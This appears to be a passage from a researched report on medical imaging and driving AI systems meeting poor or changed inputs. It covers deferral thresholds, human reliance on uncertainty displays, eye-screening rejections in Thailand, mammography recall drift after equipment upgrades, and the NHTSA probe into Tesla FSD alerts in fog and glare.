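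After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among examinations that the system had confidently tagged as normal. A programme that skipped human reading of those examinations would have missed these cancers.

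A stricter policy lets the system decide alone only when it is certain. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 Dutch examinations. They set the thresholds on half the women and tested them on the other half. The system decided 38% of cases alone, while recall and cancer detection stayed almost the same as with two radiologists. Both halves came from the same screening programme in Utrecht, so the test does not show how a new scanner would affect the thresholds.

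*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, lists workload reductions from about 38% to 63%. It does not average them, because the size of the reduction depends partly on the choice of threshold.

### What people do with displayed uncertainty

The most relevant experiment on degraded images is in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024). In an online test, 599 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Twelve of the photographs had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidences, or a conformal prediction set. The table shows how often participants were right on the degraded photographs that were hard for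 the model.

| What people saw | Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Larger sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The model's top answer was wrong for every photograph in the smaller-set group and for 90% in the larger-set group, and seeing it made people less accurate than seeing no suggestion. Prediction sets nearly doubled accuracy in the smaller-set group but gave no benefit in the larger-set group. On degraded photographs that were easy for the model, people did best with the single answer (89.6%) and worst with the set (79.5%), even though both always included the correct answer.

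Zhang and colleagues selected hard photographs that favored prediction sets. The sets for these photographs still contained the true label 90% of the time, against about 80% for degraded photographs more generally. The top ten answers contained it for only 60% and 20% of the hard photographs in the two groups. Many participants relied heavily on the sets. For the degraded photographs, 48% of those who saw sets took every answer from them, while only 3% of those who saw the top answer accepted it every time. Participants who always answer from the set will be wrong whenever it omits the true label. Those who saw sets or ten answers also took slightly longer.

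Another experiment, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), compared conformal sets with fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer equally often. Each of its 450 participants did one of three tasks. Conformal sets led to higher accuracy on all three tasks and the fastest responses on two, which suggests that people benefit when the length of the list reflects the difficulty of the case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions against using any single experiment to choose a set method or coverage level for people in general.

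In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of automatic outlines on spinal MRI scans, some with uncertainty information and some without. When they had the uncertainty information, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the resident physicians, from 2.8 to 3.7.

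Greater trust and speed are improvements only if the physicians were still finding the errors. A physician who sees most of an outline marked as certain may check that part less carefully and be more likely to miss a mistake there. Counting the errors physicians corrected and missed could reveal this problem, which measures of trust and speed cannot detect.

Studies of AI tools that did not display uncertainty raise concerns about less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00 with AI help, while their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but it is consistent with readers accepting false alarms. When radiology residents reread mammograms with AI output in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification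 and Diagnostic Confidence*, their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No comparison group reread the mammograms without AI, so the second look may itself have raised confidence.

A wider review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Signals of the system's certainty were among the features that influenced this match, but three of the 11 studies still reported over-reliance or similar biases.

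### Will people ignore the warnings?

One objection to warnings is that people stop responding when most of them are false. In the previous section's example, a good detector raised 590 flags, of which only 95 were correct. If tired staff check a random half of the flags, they will find only about 48 of those 95 degraded images. The cost rule also no longer holds, because it assumes that someone examines each case after the handover.

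One approach is to warn rarely, and only when the warning could change a decision. In the German study, alerts appeared in 0.9% of examinations in the AI group, and only after a radiologist had already judged the mammogram clear. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of all alerts, about one in 11, led to a cancer diagnosis. Examinations with an alert had a median reading time of 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled ones, so radiologists evidently did not dismiss the alerts at a glance. However, these alerts meant that the system confidently disagreed with the radiologist. A vague message that an image may be unreliable could get less attention.

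Another response is to replace the warning with an action. A deferral system can put an uncertain mammogram in the ordinary reading queue, so there is no warning to dismiss, and a planner can slow the car without asking the driver. This works while uncertain cases are few. In the scanner example, a system with correct probabilities would send two-thirds of the noisy images to a department that had planned for a tenth. The department would need a fallback, such as extra readers or a return to the old scanner. The overconfident network would send only 18%, so a manager watching the queue length might not notice much change.

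A record of warnings and staff responses would show whether staff were ignoring the warnings, but it also raises the question of blame. Korreman and Ren ask who is responsible when a clinician overlooks a flagged region or the model fails to flag an error, and whether uncertainty maps and clinicians' responses belong in the medical record.

### Which patients the system hands over

A system may abstain more often for some groups of patients than for others. In the Dutch simulation, the system was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. In the British simulation, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The diagnostic model had significantly lower specificity than the human reader in this group. The extra deferrals recovered much of the lost performance, but CoDoC still did not outperform the reader.

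Whether a higher handover rate is a disadvantage depends on what happens to the patients next. In the Dutch scheme, two radiologists read the uncertain cases, as is standard, and RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. In an eye clinic, a handover may mean another appointment and weeks of waiting, which would probably affect older patients with cataracts more often.

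A programme that wants to treat its patients equally has to compare error rates and waiting times between groups as well as handover rates, because equal handover rates would not make the system fair. Suppose one clinic has the clean scanner from the example and another has the noisy one. Cutting the noisy clinic's handover rate from 18% to 10%, to match the clean clinic's, would raise the error rate among its automatic answers from 10.4% to 12.6%.

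## What happened when medical imaging systems met poor or changed images in use?

An AI system can reject a poor or unfamiliar image or read it as usual. In Thai clinics, Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, which meant extra trips to a specialist for patients. In Scotland, a commercial breast-screening system kept reading mammograms after a software upgrade to the X-ray machines, but it flagged about three times as many women as before. Researchers discovered the increase only when they examined old records.

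### Eye screening in Thai clinics

According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a news report on the deployment, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients when Google brought its system there. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system identified signs of diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. Google had also tested a retinal algorithm on 25,326 photographs from the Thai national screening programme. All were gradable, so the test could not show how often clinics would take pictures the system rejected.

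Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that clinics with limited resources struggled to produce images that met the system's quality thresholds. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a certain standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) lists seven camera models in use across the national programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

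Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. They were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed no disease and the referral was unnecessary. The system processed photographs on remote servers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

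The rejections were a deliberate precaution, because blur or a dark area can hide the part of the retina that a diagnosis depends on. The problem was that every patient with an ungradable photograph was then automatically referred. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed this protocol during the study and had eye specialists review the photograph alongside the patient's medical records. This spared some patients a journey but used more of the specialists' time, which was scarce in Thailand.

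A larger prospective study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. Screening led to referrals for 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph. Google has since reported that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

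### How often photographs are ungradable

IDx-DR did much better in the trial that led to its US authorisation, where it could grade 96.1% of 900 patients in primary care, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Rates in ordinary screening vary far more. The table adds figures from *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012), *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023), conducted in Dominica, and *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), conducted at a health centre in Moga, India. The last two rows come from a report by the medical news service MDedge on screening at Temple University in Philadelphia.

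| Setting | What the share counts | Ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial | Patients | 3.9% |
| Thai clinics | Images | More than 20% |
| Scottish national screening | People left without a result | 7.6% |
| Dominica | People with at least one ungradable eye | 12.2% |
| Moga, judged by a person | Eyes | 7.3% |
| Moga, judged by the AI system | Eyes | 0.6% |
| Temple, specialty clinics | Photographs | 14.5% |
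| Temple, primary care | Photographs | 42.5% |

Differences in photographers' training may explain much of the gap at Temple. The specialty clinics employed a photographer trained in eye imaging, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The patients may also have differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

These rates are hard to compare because they count different things. If a system rejects 20% of images and each patient has one image per eye, between 20% and 36% of patients will have at least one rejection. The higher figure assumes that problems in the two eyes are independent, which is unlikely. In Dominica, 72 of 587 people had at least one ungradable eye, and 52 of those had two. If the same number of ungradable eyes had been distributed at random, about seven people would have had two. Age, cataract and a dim room usually affect both eyes, so the share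 of Thai patients with a rejected image was probably closer to a fifth than a third.

Product design and study rules also affect how many images are counted as ungradable. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a 2025 study from Oslo, used EyeArt, an authorised system that cannot analyse one eye alone. If one eye was ungradable, EyeArt reported both as ungradable. The researchers avoided this by uploading the good eye's images twice. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), two people judged each image, and the study counted it as ungradable if they disagreed. On average, this rule gives a higher ungradable rate than one person's judgement would.

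A low rejection rate can also mean that the quality check is too lenient, so the rate alone doesn't show that the photographs are good. In Moga, the human grader judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataract. The AI system rejected only four eyes, none of them with cataract, so it graded 46 eyes that the human grader would not. It may have graded some of them correctly, but there were no human grades to compare them with.

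### How ungradable images change the reported sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a system catches, so it depends on how researchers count patients who get no answer. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have disease that needs referral. The system can grade photographs from 900 patients, including 85 of the diseased ones. It catches 76 of those 85 and wrongly refers 41 of the 815 healthy patients it grades. The other 100 patients, 15 of them diseased, have ungradable photographs.

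| Treatment of ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 89% | 95% |
| Counted as referred | 91% | 86% |
| Counted as not referred | 76% | 95% |

All three rows describe the same system on the same day. Leaving out patients without a usable photograph shows how well the algorithm reads usable ones. Counting those patients as referred shows how well the whole programme performs, but only if they all go to the follow-up appointment. If none of them go, the last row gives the share of disease that the programme finds.

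How a programme handles patients with ungradable photographs matters little when there are few of them. The IDx-DR trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2%. If that figure applies to gradable patients and disease is equally common among ungradable ones, the programme catches between 84% and 88% of cases, depending on how many ungradable patients attend follow-up. In Temple's primary care clinics, 42.5% of photographs were ungradable. If the same share of patients were ungradable, the range would be 50% to 93%. At the upper end, 48% of healthy patients would also be referred, given the trial's specificity of 90.7%.

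Evidence is mixed on whether patients with ungradable images have more disease. In Scotland, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% still had ungradable images, so the true share with retinopathy could be from 10% to 38%. The nurses in Thailand may often have been right that patients whose photographs were rejected had no disease, but the Scottish figures would not justify skipping the follow-up.

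*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) examined a screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Apart from blood-sugar control, the factors that made an ungradable image more likely were largely those that raise the risk of eye disease. The researchers checked the records of 799 patients who had an ungradable image and a full eye examination within a year. They concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common in this group, although milder disease might be. The sample omits patients who did not attend an examination, and their eyes may have been worse.

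Some researchers avoid the problem by having the algorithm read every image, whatever its quality. Seven algorithms from five companies each analysed 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 US veterans, and their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Poor images cannot explain such large differences between the algorithms, because all seven read the same images. But the result shows that a high figure from one company's trial is a poor guide to how another product will perform in ordinary screening.

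### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The next case involved a different model of mammography machine rather than blurred or dark images. In a study published in 2023, a team led from the University of Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial AI system made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screening examinations from the Grampian region. All the mammograms came from five machines of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on this model.

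Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. At the company's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Under British double reading, using Mia as one of the two readers at this threshold would have sent at least 40% of all examinations to a third reader.

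The team gave Kheiron a sample of local examinations, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. With this setting, the monthly recall rate rose suddenly on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Information stored in the image files showed that the cause was an upgrade of each machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8 on that date. The fifth machine was not upgraded during the study.

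| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

This is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the increase. Mia itself did not change during the study. A change in the women attending, or in the season, would not have affected each machine on its own upgrade date. It would probably also have affected the human readers, but their sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher after the upgrade. The new version included several enhancements that may have altered the images, evidently without impairing the radiologists' performance.

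Kheiron then calculated separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new. The team checked them on 45,444 examinations that had not been used to set them.

| Reader | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 of 303 |
| Mia, one threshold for each version | 13.0% | 277 of 303 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 of 303 |

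The new thresholds removed about 16,000 recalls, but Mia no longer flagged 21 cancers that it had previously flagged. Its recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's and above the British limit of 9%, which applies to the combined decision of two readers and an arbitrator. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that the service had missed and that were found between screening rounds. The threshold was the main problem, since Mia's scores still ranked women with cancer above women without it most of the time (AUROC 0.95).

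A hospital could not easily repeat this repair on its own. Screening found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so a service would need about 25,000 examinations to collect 200 cancers, the number in the sample Kheiron received. Too few post-upgrade cancers were available, so the team had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold reliable. A small service might not collect enough before the manufacturer released another version.

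### Other changes of mammography equipment

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running the system at 12 screening sites in the winter of 2023 to 2024. The system read new mammograms as they arrived, but its results did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had chosen its thresholds using images from about 2016.

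After about two weeks, staff compared the percentage of women recalled by the system with the percentage recalled by the first human reader. They wanted the system's rate to be at most two percentage points higher. It exceeded that limit at both screening services, so they raised the thresholds.

| Screening service | System, first threshold | Human, same period | System, new threshold | Human, same period |
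|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought the first service to the limit, but the second was still more than five points above the human reader. The system distinguished cancers from healthy breasts equally well in the old and new data, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both. Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess recalls to several changes over eight years, including newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of cases. Unlike the Scottish team, they could not isolate one cause, because these changes had happened together.

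Results from an earlier part of the same study suggest that the machines were the cause. Google's system recalled 6.3% of women in 77,840 examinations on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% in 4,692 examinations on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Mia also recalled too many women on the newer model, after its developers had calibrated it on the older one. Because two companies' systems had similar trouble with the same new machine, a fault peculiar to one algorithm is less likely. However, Google's data came from different women on each model, so some of the difference in its recall rates may not come from the machine.

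A third example is a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026). It used 22,673 examinations from three devices to compare a commercial system's performance under one general threshold and under a separate threshold for each device. The examinations included 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device. With so few cancers, an estimated sensitivity of 85% for one device would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so differences in recall are easier to establish than differences in missed cancers.

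Both British mammography studies excluded examinations that staff had to repeat because of poor image quality. They therefore show how AI systems respond to changed images that look good to a radiologist, but provide no evidence about blurred mammograms.

### Who noticed, and what the published cases leave out

| Case | Who found the problem | How |
|---|---|---|
| Poor eye photographs in Thailand | The AI system | A quality check on every image |
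| Clouded eyes in Moga | A human grader | A second reading of the same eyes |
| Machine upgrade in Scotland | Researchers, years later | Monthly recall rates for each machine |
| Outdated threshold in London | Study staff, after two weeks | Recall rates compared with human readers |
| Newer Hologic model in Britain | Researchers, years later | Recall rates for each model |
| Three devices in Switzerland | Researchers, in past records | Performance on each device |

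In the mammography cases, people found the problem by counting the system's decisions. The simplest drift test described earlier, which compares a model's recent outputs with older ones, would probably have detected the Scottish upgrade within weeks, because so many scores moved above the threshold. Kelly and colleagues warn that smaller changes are harder to see. Recall rates in London varied substantially from week to week even when the equipment stayed the same.

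These cases show that a routine upgrade or a new machine can disrupt an AI reader while human readers notice nothing. The Scottish study also gives a good estimate of the size of the effect, because the four upgrade dates and the human readers provided natural comparisons. Hospitals cannot use these cases to estimate how likely their next upgrade is to cause trouble. That would require a count of all upgrades at hospitals that use such systems, including upgrades that caused no trouble, which hospitals have little reason to publish papers about.

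The published cases also tend to be failures that are easy to see. In Scotland and London, the system recalled too many women, which shows up quickly. At a service that screens 1,000 women a month and recalls 10% of them, an upgrade like the Scottish one would raise monthly recalls from 100 to 300. If an upgrade instead lowered the scores and sensitivity fell from 91% to 80%, the system would miss about one more woman a month, assuming eight cancers among those screened. If the human readers missed her too, her cancer might go undetected until she developed symptoms or came back for her next screening three years later.

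A drop in recalls could reveal such a change sooner, but staff may welcome the drop as an improvement. We can't conclude from the British cases that upgrades usually raise scores, because people would be less likely to notice an upgrade that lowered them.

Most of the mammography evidence also comes from past records or silent trials, in which the AI system had no influence on care. It shows what the system would have recommended, but not whether busy radiologists would have overruled it, trusted it or stopped using it. Reports from hospitals that use these systems for real decisions could fill that gap. Device adverse-event databases are meant to collect such reports, but hospitals can only report the failures they notice.

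## What happened when camera-based driving systems met glare, fog and dust?

Breast-screening staff could discover a fault by comparing recall rates over weeks or months, but a driver in fog has only seconds. An alert about degraded camera visibility therefore helps only if it comes early enough for the driver to take control. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gave such alerts too late or not at all. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise it constantly. The investigation is still open and has not established that the cars are defective.

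### The alleged defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone.

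FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road and other vehicles. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to recognise when the camera images were no longer clear enough. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system, which is now the focus of the investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and introduces degradation detection |
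| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts to develop an update to the detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation: 4 crashes, 2,410,002 vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis: 9 crashes, 3,203,754 vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests |

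In 2024 NHTSA described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, describes the alleged defect more specifically as a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both.

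These two failures need different repairs, but NHTSA did not count them separately in its summary. If the software never recognised the glare, Tesla would have to improve the detector. If it recognised the glare but warned the driver too late, Tesla could lower the alert threshold or speed up the warning.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An undetected vehicle, like the missed pedestrian in an earlier section, has no confidence score, so only an input monitor could have prompted a warning.

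NHTSA opened the engineering analysis on the day it closed the first stage. The investigation now includes 2025 and 2026 models and six recent incidents that may be related. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. The upgrade shows that NHTSA considered its concerns serious enough to continue, but the agency may still close the case without a recall.

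### What the nine crashes can show

Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning, a slower impact or no crash at all. By that estimate, the update would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA's concern covers both the original detector and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

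On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Better use of the sensor's readings could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing loses. It could do less about fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens, and it could not recover detail from a fully saturated part of the sensor. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether the capability would have helped in each of the nine crashes.

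The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. In a separate audit, described in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA had identified numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

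A search of vehicle records can also miss the worst failures, because looking for crashes in which the car logged poor visibility will not find those in which the system failed to detect it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) mentioned two ways to identify poor visibility: detection by the vehicle and allegations by consumers. In July 2026 the agency added a third, assessment after the incident, which could reveal a fog bank that the car never recorded.

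NHTSA now counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before it began. Without this rule, a crash might go uncounted because the driver grabbed the wheel, or the system disengaged, one second before impact. The count excludes near misses. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, this was the same kind of failure as in the crashes, but it was not counted because he reacted in time.

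Nobody can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. The 3.2 million is an estimate of how many vehicles have the system, and most of their driving presumably took place in good visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by weather. A useful rate would require the distance driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust, and a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions.

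### Tesla's position

Tesla's main public argument is that the driver remains responsible. According to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, the company told NHTSA that it tells drivers, in the owner's manual and other materials, that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that Tesla has made a similar argument to regulators and in court. That article covers a different investigation, but the argument applies equally to fog.

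The argument is strongest when a driver can see the fog and chooses to leave FSD engaged, and weaker when the driver does not know that the cameras have lost detail. Eyes and cameras do not fail at the same moment. For example, a driver behind a sun visor may see the road well while the sun shines straight into a camera. NHTSA wrote in July 2026 that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

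Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to someone who had posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to take over when visibility got worse. NHTSA has not shown that any of the nine drivers had read them.

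### How early an alert has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. The system takes 1 second to recognise that its view is poor and alert the driver, the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². These are illustrative values, not measurements of Tesla's cars. Splitting the delay in the earlier stopping-distance formula into recognition time t_r and takeover time t_d gives

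$$d = v(t_r+t_d)+\frac{v^2}{2a} = 30\times 3.5+\frac{30^2}{2\times 6}=105+75=180\ \text{m}$$

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the driver cannot see that far. If the system starts to react only when the stopped vehicle comes into view, the car travels 105 metres before anyone brakes, so it hits the vehicle at full speed. The table gives the same calculation for lower speeds.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Impact speed if the obstacle appears at 100 m |
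|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 105 m | 75 m | 180 m | 108 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 87.5 m | 52.1 m | 139.6 m | 78 km/h |
| 72 km/h | 70 m | 33.3 m | 103.3 m | 23 km/h |
| 54 km/h | 52.5 m | 18.8 m | 71.3 m | Stops in time |

The car could stop within 100 metres from speeds of up to about 70 km/h. It needs less distance when the vehicle ahead is moving, because only the difference in speed matters. If that vehicle keeps travelling at 20 m/s, the car needs a gap of only about 43 metres to slow to the same speed.

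At 108 km/h, an alert has to come at least 150 metres, or five seconds, before the car reaches a stopped vehicle. If it comes one second before impact, the car is only 30 metres away, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react will hit the vehicle before braking. This is why NHTSA treats an alert immediately before a crash as a failure, even though the system did warn the driver.

The system can gain time by reacting to the fog instead of waiting for an obstacle. If a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a fog bank from 300 metres away, it is still 195 metres from the fog after 1 second of recognition and 2.5 seconds of takeover, which leaves the driver ample room to slow down. Glare may come without warning. A car that rounds a bend into low sun can lose its view within a fraction of a second, so it must already have slowed down or left a larger gap.

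Automatic braking also helps. If the car in the example began to brake one second after the stopped vehicle appeared, it would hit that vehicle at about 28 km/h instead of 108. This works only if the system detects the obstacle or slows down because visibility is poor. Slowing for poor visibility is also risky, because a car that brakes hard for a harmless patch of glare may be struck from behind.

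The 2.5-second reaction time is for a driver who is paying attention. If the driver needs 5 seconds, the total rises to 255 metres. Digital Trends reports that Tesla monitors attention mainly with a camera inside the car and that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in low sun, so the monitoring may be inactive when glare is also impairing the outside cameras.

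Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's notes for a version that reached its first users in November 2026. Tesla says the version monitors drivers' attention more often when they wear hats or sunglasses and adjusts speed better in bad weather. Both changes could help in glare or fog. The notes also describe less strict monitoring in the driving profiles that permit higher speeds, at which the car travels farther before a slow driver takes over.

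### What a full account of an alert contains

NHTSA's letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), lists what an outsider would need to know to judge a degradation alert, which makes it useful beyond this case. For each condition in which the system hands control to the driver, NHTSA asks for four time intervals and a description of what the car does.

| What NHTSA asks for | Why it matters |
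|---|---|
| Time from when the fog or glare comes into view to when the system recognises it | A slow detector uses up the distance that the driver needs |
| Time from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage | The car may go on driving with a poor view |
| Time from first detection to the driver alert | The car may detect the problem without telling the driver |
| Time from the alert to disengagement | This is the driver's notice before the system gives up control |
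| Any braking or steering at or before disengagement | Slowing down gives the driver more time |

The intervals have to be measured separately for each condition and severity, because a detector that recognises thick fog in half a second may take several seconds to recognise thin dust. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Those conditions have no alert time, so an average over the recognised conditions would make the system look better than it is.

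Another request is for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. With these distances, the timing example could be used to test the real system. For instance, if FSD could identify a stopped vehicle in fog only within 80 metres, the driver assumed in the example could not avoid it at 108 km/h, however prominent the alert.

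NHTSA asks for the confidence value at which each alert appears. Such a threshold protects the driver only if the system's confidence score changes when the image gets worse. Changes to the camera software can also shift the scores, as the upgrade to the Scottish mammography machines did, so NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds when it developed or deployed photon counting.

The agency wants the numbers of true and false alarms, and of correct and incorrect decisions not to warn, for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training and test data. A detector tested mostly on clear roads could have high overall accuracy and still miss much of the fog.

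Developers have a reason to make such a detector less sensitive, because false alarms annoy drivers and can make a car brake unnecessarily. But raising the alarm threshold also makes the detector miss more degraded images, so a developer who reported only the drop in false alarms could hide a drop in detection. NHTSA asks for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the braking they cause, along with any effect on missed detections.

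The form of an alert also affects whether drivers notice it in time. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what evidence Tesla had about drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A silent alert works only when the driver looks at the screen. If a driver glances at it every six seconds, the alert goes unnoticed for three seconds on average, which at 108 km/h adds 90 metres to the 180 in the example. A quieter alert could still be sensible if the red one often appeared when no action was necessary, since drivers may learn to ignore frequent alarms.

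In its 2024 request, NHTSA asked Tesla to count the visual alerts, visual alerts with a sound, and alerts that were not driver-facing during drives that ended in crashes. A car could detect poor visibility and record it internally without warning the driver. The agency also asked how each alert managed the confidence that the system conveyed to the driver. A smooth drive can suggest that everything is fine, and a small yellow message has to overcome that impression.

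### Would radar have helped?

Radar sends out its own radio waves, so sunlight does not dazzle it, and these waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does. Radar could therefore have detected a vehicle ahead when the cameras could not. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

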